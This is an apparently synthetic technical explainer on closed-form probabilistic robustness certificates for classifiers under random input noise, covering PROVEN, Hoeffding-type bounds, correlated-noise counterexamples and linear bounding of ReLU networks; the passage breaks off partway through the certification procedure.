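# Closed-form bounds on the probability that random input noise changes a classifier's prediction

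## Robustness to random noise and to chosen perturbations

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Small changes to the input can change its prediction. These changes may be random, such as noise from a camera sensor, or an attacker may choose them to cause an error, in which case the altered input is called an adversarial example. Many neural networks that almost always fail under attack rarely fail under random noise. Closed-form bounds are formulas that give an upper limit on the probability that random noise changes the prediction. They need only the noise level and a few numbers computed from the classifier, with no trial runs on noisy inputs. The best-known come from *PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018), which converts existing proofs about chosen perturbations into statements about random noise.

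### Scores, margins and additive noise

A classifier with K classes turns an input x, which is a list of n numbers, into K scores f_1(x), …, f_K(x) and predicts the class with the highest score. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, n is 3,072. Fix one input x₀ and call its predicted class c. The margin against a rival class t is

g_t(x) = f_c(x) − f_t(x).

The prediction holds against t while this margin is positive, and it holds outright while all K − 1 margins are positive.

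The noisy input is X = x₀ + Z, where x₀ and the classifier are fixed and Z is a random vector with a known distribution. The failure probability is the probability that at least one margin is zero or negative at X. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) expresses it as the integral of the noise density over the region where some rival's score is at least that of c. Many formulas treat one rival at a time. Adding up the K − 1 single-rival probabilities gives an upper bound on the failure probability, because the probability that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their probabilities.

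Definitions of probabilistic robustness differ in what they count as a success. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, counts a success when the noisy input keeps the original prediction, whereas Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compare the noisy prediction with the true label. The two definitions agree when the original prediction is correct, but when it is wrong, Zhao's definition still counts a success if the noise leaves it unchanged.

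### Two certificates that do not replace each other

A worst-case certificate of radius ε is a proof that no perturbation of size up to ε changes the prediction at x₀. Size usually means either the largest change to any coordinate or the Euclidean length of the perturbation. A probabilistic certificate is a proof that the failure probability is at most η under a stated noise distribution.

A classifier can be much more robust to random noise than to chosen perturbations. Suppose an image has n = 10,000 pixels and the margin is the sum of the pixel values minus a constant, with a value of 5 at x₀. An attacker who darkens every pixel by 0.0005 brings the margin to zero, so no worst-case certificate can reach that radius. Now suppose each pixel independently moves up or down by 0.01, twenty times as far, with equal probability. Most of the changes cancel, so the margin typically moves by about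 √10,000 × 0.01 = 1. The probability that it falls by at least 5 is roughly 3 in 10 million.

Conversely, a worst-case certificate does not always ensure robustness to random noise. The same classifier has a valid worst-case certificate at radius 0.0004, but independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel changes its prediction about 31% of the time. A worst-case certificate determines the probability of a change only when the noise never leaves the certified region, in which case that probability is zero.

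Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, gave a general result for classifiers whose decision boundary (the surface where the prediction changes) is nearly flat. If the input has n dimensions and the nearest point of the boundary is at distance r, a perturbation in a random direction must have a length of about √n × r to reach the boundary. For the 224-by-224 colour images common in computer vision, √n is 388. They also found that the factor drops to √(n/m) for an attacker who can search only within a random subspace of dimension m, so it is 10 when m is 1% of n.

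Trained networks show the same gap. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, attacked a ResNet50 network on ImageNet photographs and succeeded on 94.2% of them. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations, up to ten times as long as the successful attack, on each of those photographs. At least one of the 2,000 changed the prediction for only 2.5% of the photographs. Random perturbations succeeded more often against two-class networks on the much smaller CIFAR-10 images. At ten times the attack's length, at least one changed the prediction for about 41% of the attackable test images. If the decision boundary were flat and lay at the attack's distance, that share would be about 3 in 100,000. Either the boundaries curve or the attack missed closer misclassified points, so the √n rule is a poor basis for a guarantee.

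The two properties are still related. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that adversarial examples and errors under Gaussian noise are manifestations of the same phenomenon, so progress on one should help the other. Later measurements support this mainly in one direction. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in several ways and measured its accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, and the average probability that a correctly classified image stays correctly classified under uniform noise.

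| Training of the ResNet-18 | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Stays correct, noise size 0.03 | Stays correct, noise size 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 47.07% |
| On images with uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 99.12% | 70.48% |
| On adversarial examples | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% |

Training against attacks also improved resistance to noise, but it lowered clean accuracy by eleven points. Resistance to attacks did not improve with training on noise. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) had already reported a similar result from a control experiment, in which networks trained on random pixel noise still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial examples. The paper explains this by the cancellation in the toy classifier, since zero-mean noise has an expected effect of zero along any fixed direction.

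The relevant certificate depends on whether perturbations are random or chosen by an attacker. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argued that worst-case robustness is too strong a requirement when there is no attacker, because a failure on a very unlikely input may be acceptable. Webb and colleagues similarly argued that most applications tolerate some risk, and that a yes-or-no answer does not measure that risk once a single counterexample exists. A low probability of failure under random noise gives little assurance against an attacker. Sutton and colleagues call it dangerous for a classifier to be robust to random noise but vulnerable to attack, because random testing will not reveal the vulnerability. Some methods use random noise to certify robustness against chosen perturbations. Randomized smoothing, for example, averages predictions over noisy copies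 of an input, but as Zhao points out, its purpose is to certify a worst-case radius.

### The noise models

A probabilistic certificate means nothing without its noise distribution. Four models recur in the literature, all with mean zero.

| Noise | How the coordinates move | Standard deviation per coordinate | Everyday source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Independently, each along a bell curve | σ | Electronic noise in a camera sensor |
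| Uniform in a box | Independently, each to any value between −ε and ε with equal likelihood | ε/√3 ≈ 0.58ε | Rounding to a fixed set of levels (quantization) |
| Plus-or-minus ε | Independently, each by exactly ε, up or down with equal chance | ε | A digital reading that lands one level too high or too low |
| Correlated Gaussian | Together, as a covariance matrix Σ prescribes | Square root of the matching diagonal entry of Σ | Flickering light, or a filter that smears sensor noise over neighbouring pixels |

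Quantization noise is small. Rounding to the 256 brightness levels of an 8-bit image moves a pixel by at most 1/510, or about 0.002, on a scale from 0 to 1. Modelling this noise as uniform is an idealisation, since rounding error depends on the image.

For a given ε, plus-or-minus noise has three times the variance of uniform noise, and the largest variance possible for any zero-mean noise between −ε and ε. A description of noise should therefore include its distribution as well as its size. Zhang and colleagues found that the ordinarily trained network kept a correct prediction 47% of the time under uniform noise of nominal size 0.12 and 31% under Gaussian noise of the same nominal size.

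Correlation can matter more than either. In the toy classifier, independent Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01 typically moves the margin by 1, and failure is a five-standard-deviation event. If the lighting flickers so that all 10,000 pixels shift together by one Gaussian amount with the same σ, the shifts don't cancel, so the margin typically moves by 100 and the prediction fails about 48% of the time. A certificate for independent noise does not cover this case. The harm from correlation depends on the classifier, however, and one that compares the left half of the image with the right half would be unaffected by the flicker.

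### Three meanings of "confidence"

Papers on this subject use the word "confidence" for quantities that have little to do with each other.

When Weng and colleagues certify a noise level "with 99.99% confidence", they mean that at least 99.99% of noise draws at the given input leave the predicted class ahead of the rival (η = 0.0001). They establish this without sampling, so it has no sampling error.

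Methods that run the classifier on random noisy inputs and infer a bound from the results have a sampling confidence, 1 − δ, which is separate from the failure probability. In *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*, Anderson and Sojoudi (2020) give a theorem that bounds the failure probability by η, and this bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the samples. An unlucky set of samples would therefore produce a false certificate, whatever the value of η. Anderson and Sojoudi set δ to 0.00001 in their experiments.

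Both quantities above describe a single input, while accuracy is measured over a whole test set. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) averages a loss over both the possible inputs and the noise, and presents this as an extension of the single-input measure of Webb and colleagues. Such averages don't show how failures are distributed across inputs. An average of 99% could mean that every image fails once in a hundred draws, or that one image in a hundred always fails. PRBench therefore also reports the share of correctly classified images whose failure probability stays below a threshold. For the ordinarily trained network at noise size 0.03, the average was 97.64%, but only 89.82% of images had a failure probability of 1% or less.

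A single result may involve three different percentages: with 99.999% sampling confidence, at least 90% of test images have a failure probability of at most 1%.

### Bounds, approximations and estimates

A guaranteed upper bound on the failure probability is never below the true value if the stated assumptions hold, but it may be far above it. An approximation relies on a simplification, such as treating the decision boundary as flat, and may be too high or too low. An estimate is computed from random samples and changes from run to run; a confidence interval around it contains the true value with probability 1 − δ.

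Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, make a similar distinction between "sound" methods, whose proofs are always valid, and "probably sound" methods, whose proofs are valid with a preset probability. They prefer sound bounds for high-risk uses, whereas Webb and colleagues gave up guarantees to get accurate figures on larger networks. A closed-form expression can be a guaranteed bound or an approximation that looks just like one, so one has to check the derivation before calling a figure certified.

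### Why a formula is worth having

Computing the failure probability exactly is infeasible for large networks. With uniform noise on a finite grid of inputs, this probability is the number of failing inputs divided by the total, so computing it requires counting the failing inputs. Even finding one is an NP-complete problem, which means no known algorithm is fast in all cases. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, proved that counting them all is #P-complete, as hard as counting every solution of a logical formula. Their exact algorithm keeps halving the input region until each piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, but they report that it cannot handle even moderately large networks. Boetius and colleagues point out that particular cases may still be solvable, and their method solves a benchmark on aircraft collision avoidance in 21 seconds on average.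 For classifiers in general, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, still describe the probability as intractable to compute directly, so they train against a bound on it.

An alternative to a closed-form bound is to add noise many times and count the errors. This works well when failures are common. If the true failure probability is p, the relative error after N trials is about 1/√(Np). For one input, estimating a probability of 1 in 100 to within 10% therefore takes about 10,000 runs of the network, and estimating a probability of 1 in a million takes about 100 million. Webb and colleagues used a specialised rare-event method for this reason.

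A closed-form bound takes the same amount of computation however small the chosen failure probability η is, and it has no sampling error. One can also solve it for the largest noise level at which the failure probability provably stays below η. The bound requires a margin whose random changes have a distribution that is known or easy to bound. A linear score has such a margin, but a neural network does not, so its certificate has to use linear bounds on the margin, which may be loose.

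## The failure probability of a linear score

A linear score has the margin g(x) = a·x + d. Here a is a list of n weights, one for each input coordinate, a·x is the sum a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ, and d is a constant. Its failure probability has an exact formula under Gaussian noise and simple upper bounds under bounded noise. Closed-form certificates for neural networks use the same formulas, because they replace the network's margin with a linear function that never exceeds it.

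Adding zero-mean noise Z to the input x₀ changes the margin to

g(x₀ + Z) = μ + a·Z, where μ = a·x₀ + d.

The margin at the clean input, μ, is positive and is also the average margin under noise. The prediction fails against the rival when a·Z ≤ −μ, so the failure probability is the probability that the weighted sum a·Z falls at least μ below its mean of zero.

The sum of the weights' absolute values, ‖a‖₁, determines the worst case. An attacker who can move every coordinate by up to ε can lower the margin by up to ε‖a‖₁, so a worst-case certificate holds for every ε below μ/‖a‖₁. The effect of independent noise depends instead on the square root of the sum of the squared weights, ‖a‖₂. If the noise in each coordinate has standard deviation σ, the margin has standard deviation σ‖a‖₂. When many weights are of similar size, ‖a‖₂ is much smaller than ‖a‖₁.

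### Gaussian noise

A weighted sum of jointly Gaussian variables is itself Gaussian. If Z has covariance matrix Σ, then a·Z has mean zero and variance aΣaᵀ, which is the sum of aᵢΣᵢⱼaⱼ over all pairs of coordinates. The failure probability is therefore

Φ(−μ/√(aΣaᵀ)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is at most z. Weng and colleagues write their version with an approximation sign, but for a linear score the formula is exact.

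For independent noise with the same σ in every coordinate, the formula becomes Φ(−μ/(σ‖a‖₂)). Since μ/‖a‖₂ is the Euclidean distance from x₀ to the decision boundary, the failure probability depends only on this distance divided by σ. The formula also gives the largest σ that keeps the failure probability at or below a chosen level. For a level of 0.0001, this is σ = μ/(3.719‖a‖₂), because a standard Gaussian variable falls below −3.719 with probability 0.0001.

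Correlation in the noise changes only the margin's variance, aΣaᵀ. When all coordinates shift together, as under flickering light, the margin has standard deviation σ|a₁ + … + aₙ|. If all the weights have the same sign, this equals σ‖a‖₁, the largest standard deviation any correlation can produce.

*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) bounds the noise level at which a linear classifier's failure probability reaches η. For Gaussian noise, this level lies between two multiples of μ/√(aΣaᵀ). At η = 0.0001, those multiples are 0.23 and 1.01, and the exact multiple is 0.27.

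### Hoeffding's inequality for bounded noise

Bounded noise has no such exact formula in general, because the distribution of a·Z depends on the distribution of every coordinate. A tail inequality avoids this problem. Hoeffding (1994), in *Probability Inequalities for sums of Bounded Random Variables*, a reprint of a 1963 paper, bounded the tail of a sum of independent variables using only the endpoints of their ranges. For independent, zero-mean noise in [−ε, ε], the result is

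failure probability ≤ exp(−μ²/(2ε²‖a‖₂²)).

The four-step proof uses the moment generating function, which is the average of exp(sW) for a random variable W, as a function of the number s.

1. For any s > 0, failure means that exp(−s a·Z) is at least exp(sμ). A non-negative variable reaches a level L with probability at most its mean divided by L (Markov's inequality). The failure probability is therefore at most exp(−sμ) times the mean of exp(−s a·Z).

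2. Because the coordinates are independent, the mean of exp(−s a·Z) is the product of the means of exp(−s aᵢZᵢ).

3. Each term W = −aᵢZᵢ has mean zero and lies in an interval of length 2ε|aᵢ|. Let K(s) be the logarithm of the mean of exp(sW). Then K(0) = 0, and K′(0) = 0 because W has mean zero. The second derivative K″(s) is the variance of W after one reweights its distribution by exp(sW). The reweighted variable still lies in the same interval, and no variable in an interval of length ℓ has a variance above ℓ²/4, so K″(s) ≤ ε²aᵢ². Integrating twice gives K(s) ≤ s²ε²aᵢ²/2.

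4. Combining the steps bounds the failure probability by exp(−sμ + s²ε²‖a‖₂²/2) for every s > 0. The smallest value occurs at s = μ/(ε²‖a‖₂²) and is the formula above.

Setting the bound equal to η gives the largest noise level that the formula certifies:

ε = μ/(‖a‖₂√(2 ln(1/η))).

At η = 0.0001 the square root is 4.292.

### Symmetry is unnecessary, but the mean must be right

The second step needs independence and the third needs bounded noise with mean zero, but neither needs the noise to be symmetric. Weng and colleagues nevertheless assume symmetry in their version, so that they can turn a statement about low values of the sum into one about high values before applying Hoeffding's inequality. This step is unnecessary because the inequality holds in both directions. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* states it for any independent bounded variables, as does *Large deviations for sums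 of partly dependent random variables* (Janson, 2002), which also gives the lower tail explicitly. Weng and colleagues list non-symmetric noise as future work, but their formula already covers it. For example, the bound applies if each coordinate independently falls by ε with probability 0.1 and rises by ε/9 otherwise, because this noise is bounded and has mean zero.

An error in the mean matters much more. If the noise has mean m in each coordinate, the mean margin becomes μ + m(a₁ + … + aₙ), which must replace μ in the formula. Clipping can introduce such a bias. A black pixel cannot become darker, so ±ε noise raises it by ε/2 on average.

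### Sharper constants when the distribution is known

Hoeffding's inequality must hold even for plus-or-minus ε noise, which has three times the variance of uniform noise. Uniform noise also has a smaller moment generating function, and using it in the third step gives

failure probability ≤ exp(−3μ²/(2ε²‖a‖₂²)).

The proof compares two power series. For a variable U uniform on [−ε, ε], the mean of exp(sU) is the sum over j of (sε)²ʲ/(2j+1)!. For a Gaussian variable with the same variance, ε²/3, the terms are (sε)²ʲ/(6ʲj!). The first two terms of the series agree, and every later term is smaller for the uniform variable because (2j+1)! is larger than 6ʲj!. The certified ε therefore grows by a factor of √3.

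Arbel, Marchal and Nguyen (2019), in *On strict sub-Gaussianity, optimal proxy variance and symmetry for bounded random variables*, call a variable strictly sub-Gaussian if its moment generating function never exceeds that of a Gaussian with the same mean and variance. For independent noise with this property, the true variance can replace ε² in Hoeffding's formula. No smaller number would work in the third step, because the two moment generating functions agree to second order around s = 0.

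A symmetric variable need not be strictly sub-Gaussian. Arbel and colleagues give the example of a variable that equals −ε or ε with probability p/2 each and is otherwise zero, which is not strictly sub-Gaussian when p is below 1/3. Suppose a score depends on a single coordinate with this noise, p is 0.01, and the margin vanishes when the coordinate falls by ε. The true failure probability is 0.005, but putting the variance pε² into the exponential formula gives exp(−50), or about 2 × 10⁻²². A low variance alone therefore doesn't justify a sharper constant.

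Noise that takes N equally likely, equally spaced values lies between the plus-or-minus and uniform cases. *Optimal sub-Gaussian variance proxy for 3-mass distributions* (2025) proves that such noise is strictly sub-Gaussian, meaning that its variance is its optimal variance proxy. If the values run from −ε to ε, the variance is ε²(N+1)/(3(N−1)). Two levels give Hoeffding's original formula. Three levels increase the certified ε by 22%, and the increase approaches a factor of √3 as N grows.

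### A worked example

In this example, n = 784, the number of pixels in a 28-by-28 MNIST image of a handwritten digit. Every weight is 1/28, so ‖a‖₂ = 1 and ‖a‖₁ = 28. The margin is μ = 0.5, and the tolerated failure probability is η = 0.0001. For independent Gaussian noise, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 0.1344 on σ. The table gives the corresponding limits for bounded noise, rounded down so that the certified values remain valid.

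| Method | Noise | Largest ε |
|---|---|---|
| Cantelli's inequality | Uniform, uncorrelated coordinates | 0.0086 |
| Worst-case certificate | Any noise between −ε and ε | 0.0178 |
| Hoeffding's inequality | Independent, mean zero | 0.1164 |
| Gaussian comparison for symmetric noise | Independent, symmetric | 0.1249 |
| Exponential bound with the uniform constant | Independent, uniform | 0.2017 |
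| Normal approximation (not a certificate) | Independent, uniform | 0.2328 |

Hoeffding's inequality certifies 6.5 times as much noise as the worst-case certificate, and the uniform constant raises this to 11.3 times. Both limits are sensitive to the mean of the noise. If the noise darkened every pixel by 0.01 on average, the mean margin would drop from 0.5 to 0.22 and Hoeffding's limit from 0.1164 to 0.0512.

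Allowing for several rivals has a smaller effect on the limit. With ten classes and the same margin against each of the nine rivals, one can give each rival a failure probability of η/9. The limit from Hoeffding's inequality falls only to 0.1046, because the formula depends on η only through its logarithm.

Cantelli's inequality uses only the variance v of a·Z and bounds the failure probability by v/(v + μ²). This bound falls so slowly as the margin grows that its limit in the example is below the worst-case radius. For strictly sub-Gaussian noise, it is tighter than the exponential bound only when it exceeds about 28%. However, it holds for dependent noise if the variance of the sum is known.

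The normal approximation treats a·Z as Gaussian with the correct variance. It is very accurate in this example, where correcting for the fourth moment of the uniform distribution changes the estimated failure probability by about 1%. Bentkus and Dzindzalieta (2015), in *A tight Gaussian bound for weighted sums of Rademacher random variables*, quote a general error bound for the approximation with a constant of 0.56, but it is too loose to prove this accuracy. It allows an error of 0.026 in the example, which is 260 times the tolerated failure probability. The approximation can also be seriously wrong when few weights matter. With two equal weights, noise of plus or minus ε, and a prediction that fails only if both coordinates fall, the failure probability is 1/4, but the approximation gives 0.079.

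Bentkus and Dzindzalieta proved that the tail probability of a weighted sum of independent random signs is at most 3.178 times that of its Gaussian counterpart, and that no smaller constant works. They also extended the result to sums of independent symmetric variables divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. For symmetric noise in [−ε, ε], that root is at most ε‖a‖₂, so the failure probability is at most 3.178 × Φ(−μ/(ε‖a‖₂)). Symmetry improves the guarantee here, raising the limit from 0.1164 to 0.1249.

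One can also calculate the exact distribution by convolving the densities of the independent terms, which means combining them over all ways of reaching each total. Weng and colleagues suggest this method when n is small. On a computer, convolution normally requires a grid of values, and rounding each term down to the grid ensures that the failure probability is not underestimated. The method is numerical rather than closed-form, but it removes almost all of the tail gap. For plus-or-minus ε noise with equal weights, it reduces to counting sign patterns, which gives a limit just under 0.1346.

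The difference between 0.1164 and 0.1346 is the tail gap for plus-or-minus noise, where Hoeffding's inequality already uses the correct variance. *An asymptotically Gaussian bound on the Rademacher tails* (2010) explains why some gap is unavoidable with this kind of proof. Even for a Gaussian variable, the best exponential bound on the probability of exceeding x standard deviations is exp(−x²/2), which omits a factor of order 1/x. At x = 3.719, the exponential bound is about ten times the true probability. According to *On Hoeffding's inequalities* (Bentkus, 2004), no one improved Hoeffding's inequalities until 1995, when Talagrand inserted missing factors in two of them.

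A moderate gap in ε can correspond to an enormous gap in probability. At the noise level where Hoeffding's inequality guarantees a failure probability of at most 1 in 10,000, uniform noise causes failure in fewer than 1 in 10 trillion draws.

### When the worst-case certificate is better

Dividing Hoeffding's limit by the worst-case radius gives

(‖a‖₁/‖a‖₂)/√(2 ln(1/η)).

The ratio ‖a‖₁/‖a‖₂ measures how widely the score spreads its weight over the coordinates. It is 1 if only one weight is non-zero, √k if k weights are equal and the rest are zero, and never more than √n. Its square therefore acts as an effective number of coordinates.

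At η = 0.0001, Hoeffding's inequality certifies a larger noise radius than the worst-case certificate only if the effective number exceeds 2 ln(10,000), which is 18.4, so a score with equal weights needs at least 19 of them. The threshold rises to 27.6 at η = 0.000001, because a stricter tolerance shrinks Hoeffding's radius and leaves the worst-case radius unchanged. For uniform noise, the sharper constant divides these thresholds by three, so seven equal weights are enough at η = 0.0001.

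Hoeffding's inequality gives a weaker certificate than the worst-case bound in such cases because it ignores the largest possible value of the sum. With k equal weights and ε just below the worst-case radius, failure is impossible, but Hoeffding's bound is about exp(−k/2), which is 61% for k = 1. Both certificates are valid for independent noise, so one can use whichever gives the larger ε.

Most scores with many inputs are well above the threshold. Franceschi and colleagues found that for noise uniform in a box, the tolerable random noise exceeds the worst-case radius by a factor of order ‖a‖₁/‖a‖₂, with constants that depend on η. They also showed that for weights pointing in a random direction, this ratio approaches √(2n/π), or about 0.8√n. With 784 inputs, it is about 22, compared with 28 for equal weights. If the classifier uses only one coordinate, the noise does not average out.

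### Correlated noise

The 2019 conference version of *PROVEN* contains a remark, absent from the preprint, that the bounded-noise result extends to correlated variables if the weighted sum is symmetric. The remark is false if it means that the same formula remains valid.

Hoeffding's bound can fail when the noise coordinates are dependent. Suppose all coordinates share one random sign, so that either every pixel rises by ε or every pixel falls by ε, with equal probability. Each coordinate is still bounded and symmetric. With equal positive weights, a·Z is either ε‖a‖₁ or −ε‖a‖₁, so the sum is symmetric too. If μ = ε‖a‖₁, the prediction fails whenever the sign is negative, which has probability 1/2, but Hoeffding's formula gives exp(−n/2), or about 1 in 10¹⁷⁰ for 784 pixels. The second step of the proof fails because the mean of the product no longer equals the product of the means.

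A better formula cannot fix the claim without further assumptions. When the sum is symmetric, the failure probability is at most 1/2, and noise with a shared sign reaches 1/2 at every ε from the worst-case radius upwards. A guarantee that allowed arbitrary dependence would therefore have to jump from 0 to 1/2 at that radius. In the worked example, it could not certify any ε above the worst-case limit of 0.0178.

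Hoeffding's formula can also fail when the noise in different pixels is uncorrelated but not independent. Suppose all 784 pixels fall by ε with probability 1/1,568, all rise by ε with the same probability, and otherwise a randomly chosen half rise by ε while the rest fall by ε. Every pair of pixels is uncorrelated, and the sum is distributed symmetrically around zero. At the noise level that the formula certifies for η = 0.0001, the prediction fails with probability 1/1,568, more than six times the tolerated value. If the noise is jointly Gaussian, uncorrelated coordinates are independent, so the covariance matrix fully describes the dependence between them.

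Hoeffding's formula still holds under some kinds of dependence. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality gives the same exponent whenever the coordinates can be ordered so that each has mean zero given all earlier ones. This covers noise whose strength varies together across an image, for example with sensor temperature, as long as the sign of each pixel's error is an independent fair coin toss.

Weng and colleagues also suggest that their results may extend to some forms of negative correlation, where the signs of the weights matter. Dubhashi and Ranjan (1996), in *Balls and Bins*, proved that Hoeffding's bound holds for sums of negatively associated variables. Variables are negatively associated if any increasing function of some of them has a non-positive covariance with any increasing function of the others. *Probabilistic Tools for the Analysis of Randomized Optimization Heuristics* (2018) describes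 a related result by Panconesi and Srinivasan for binary variables.

Dubhashi and Ranjan's proof also works for a weighted sum if all the weights have the same sign. If the signs are mixed, the bound can fail. For example, suppose two coordinates always move by ε in opposite directions, their weights are 1 and −1, and the margin is 2ε. The weighted changes always have the same sign, so they add up and the failure probability is 1/2, but the formula gives exp(−1), or about 37%. A classifier that compares one part of an image with another has weights of both signs, so negative association alone does not make the certificate valid.

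If each coordinate depends on only a few others, a weaker bound holds. Janson divides the coordinates into groups of mutually independent ones and divides Hoeffding's exponent by the number of groups. Suppose a filter replaces the noise at each pixel with the average of independent noise over a 3-by-3 block. Pixels whose blocks do not overlap are independent, so nine groups suffice. Dividing the exponent by nine divides the certified ε by three, from 0.1164 to 0.0388 in the worked example, which is still about twice the worst-case limit. In the counterexample, where all pixels share one sign, each pixel needs its own group, and the bound becomes exp(−1/2), or 61%, which is above the true value of 1/2.

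Knowing how the correlation arises can give a tighter bound. The filtered noise is a linear function of the independent noise before filtering, so a·Z is also a weighted sum of those independent sources. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the sources, including those just outside the image that affect its border pixels, gives a bound of 0.1203. Cantelli's inequality still applies when we know only the variance of the sum, and for the shared sign it gives exactly 1/2.

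## From linear scores to neural networks

Applying the formulas for linear scores to a neural network requires a linear function that never exceeds the network's margin. Methods for worst-case certificates already compute such functions, and PROVEN reuses them.

### Enclosing the margin between two linear functions

The linear bounds come from three related methods. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced Fast-Lin. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) generalised it to CROWN, which has tighter bounds and covers more types of network. *CNN-Cert* (Boopathy, Weng and colleagues, 2018) extended both to convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position of an image.

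The simplest networks of this kind alternate two operations. A linear layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, plus constants, and each sum y belongs to one neuron. The ReLU function then replaces y with max(y, 0). The last layer is linear and produces the class scores. The aim is to find two linear functions that satisfy

g_L(x) ≤ g(x) ≤ g_U(x)

for every x in the box of radius ε, meaning every input whose coordinates all lie within ε of those of x₀.

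The first step is to find the range of each neuron's value before the ReLU. In the first layer this value is y = w·x + b, so within the box it stays between l = w·x₀ + b − ε‖w‖₁ and u = w·x₀ + b + ε‖w‖₁. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU leaves y unchanged, and if u ≤ 0, the output is always zero. The ReLU is linear within the box in both cases, so only neurons with l < 0 < u need an approximation.

For those neurons, the second step places one straight line above the ReLU and one below it. The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, at y = l and y = u:

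ReLU(y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l).

The lower line passes through the origin with some slope α:

αy ≤ ReLU(y), for any α from 0 to 1.

Fast-Lin gives both lines the same slope, u/(u − l). CROWN sets the lower line's slope, α, to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise. This choice minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU, αl²/2 + (1 − α)u²/2, which is linear in α and so has its minimum at 0 or 1. In the first layer, where the range is centred on the neuron's value at x₀, the lower line's slope is 1 if that value is zero or positive and 0 if it is negative. For smooth functions such as tanh and the sigmoid, CROWN builds the two lines from tangents and chords.

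The third step, back-substitution, carries these lines back to the input. The margin is a weighted sum of the last ReLU outputs, plus a constant. To get a lower bound, one replaces each output that has a positive weight with its lower line and each output that has a negative weight with its upper line. The result is linear in the values y of that layer, which are themselves weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. One collects the weights, replaces the previous layer's ReLUs in the same way, and continues until only the input remains:

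g_L(x) = a_L·x + d_L.

Swapping the two kinds of line gives g_U. The same calculation gives the ranges of deeper neurons, treating each neuron as if it were the network's output and working forward one layer at a time.

Bounding the margin directly can give a tighter result than bounding the two scores separately. A neuron that contributes equally to both scores has zero weight in the margin. Separate bounds would use the neuron's lower line for one score and its upper line for the other, so the gap between the lines would loosen the bound on the margin.

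A convolution is a linear operation, so Fast-Lin and CROWN can treat it as an ordinary layer with a very large table of weights. CNN-Cert keeps it in convolutional form, which made it up to 17 times as fast in Boopathy and colleagues' experiments. Batch normalisation (a rescaling of each layer's values) is also linear after training. In a residual block, which adds its input to its output, the added input contributes to the weights. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several values, isn't linear, so it needs its own pair of linear bounds.

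The worst-case test for a linear score now applies to the lower function g_L. Its smallest value in the box is μ_L − ε‖a_L‖₁, where μ_L = g_L(x₀) is its value at the clean input. If this minimum is positive, no perturbation in the box changes the prediction to that rival.

The ranges l and u depend on ε, so the lines, a_L, and d_L depend on it too. Because of this, no simple formula gives the largest certified ε. All three methods search for it by bisection, testing one value and then a larger one if the test succeeds or a smaller one if it fails.

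The calculation gives up tightness for speed. Zhang and colleagues report a running time of order m²n³ for m layers of n neurons, and they certified networks with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute per image on a single processor core. Weng and colleagues tested Fast-Lin on a two-layer network with 20 neurons per layer, small enough for an exact method. The average certified radius was 0.031, while the smallest perturbation that changed the prediction averaged 0.078.

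### PROVEN's theorem

Theorem 3.1 of PROVEN transfers the linear bounds to random inputs. Suppose g_L(x) ≤ g(x) ≤ g_U(x) everywhere in the box, and the noisy input X always lies in the box. Then for every number s,

P[g_L(X) > s] ≤ P[g(X) > s] ≤ P[g_U(X) > s].

For every noise draw, g(X) is at least g_L(X), so any draw that makes g_L(X) greater than s also makes g(X) greater than s. The probability that g(X) exceeds s is therefore at least the probability that g_L(X) does. By the same argument, it is at most the probability that g_U(X) exceeds s.

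Weng and colleagues gave a longer proof in their preprint, writing the larger function as the smaller one plus a non-negative random term. Comparing single draws avoids having to consider how that term depends on the rest. It also shows that the noise may be correlated or skewed. The theorem states that X must have mean x₀, but the proof never uses this. The only essential condition is that X stays in the box, because the linear bounds may fail outside it. Gaussian noise can leave the box, so it needs separate treatment.

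Setting s = 0 gives the result that matters for certification:

failure probability against this rival ≤ P[g_L(X) ≤ 0].

The right-hand side is the failure probability of a linear score, so the earlier formulas apply. If the noise coordinates are independent, have mean zero and lie between −ε and ε, Hoeffding's inequality gives

failure probability ≤ exp(−μ_L²/(2ε²‖a_L‖₂²)), provided that μ_L is positive.

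If μ_L is zero or negative, there is no guarantee.

PROVEN also has a formula, based on g_U, for an upper limit on how reliable the prediction can be. With Hoeffding's inequality, this limit is useful only if g_U(x₀) is negative. That cannot happen, because g_U(x₀) is at least g(x₀), which is positive because c is the predicted class. The closed-form version of PROVEN can therefore prove that a prediction is reliable under noise, but not that it is unreliable.

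### The procedure

To find the largest noise level with a failure probability of at most η, one proceeds as follows.

1. Choose a trial value of ε.
2. Compute the range of every neuron for a box of this radius, choose the lines, and back-substitute to obtain a_L and d_L.
3. Calculate μ_L = a_L·x₀ + d_L. If it is not positive, the trial fails.
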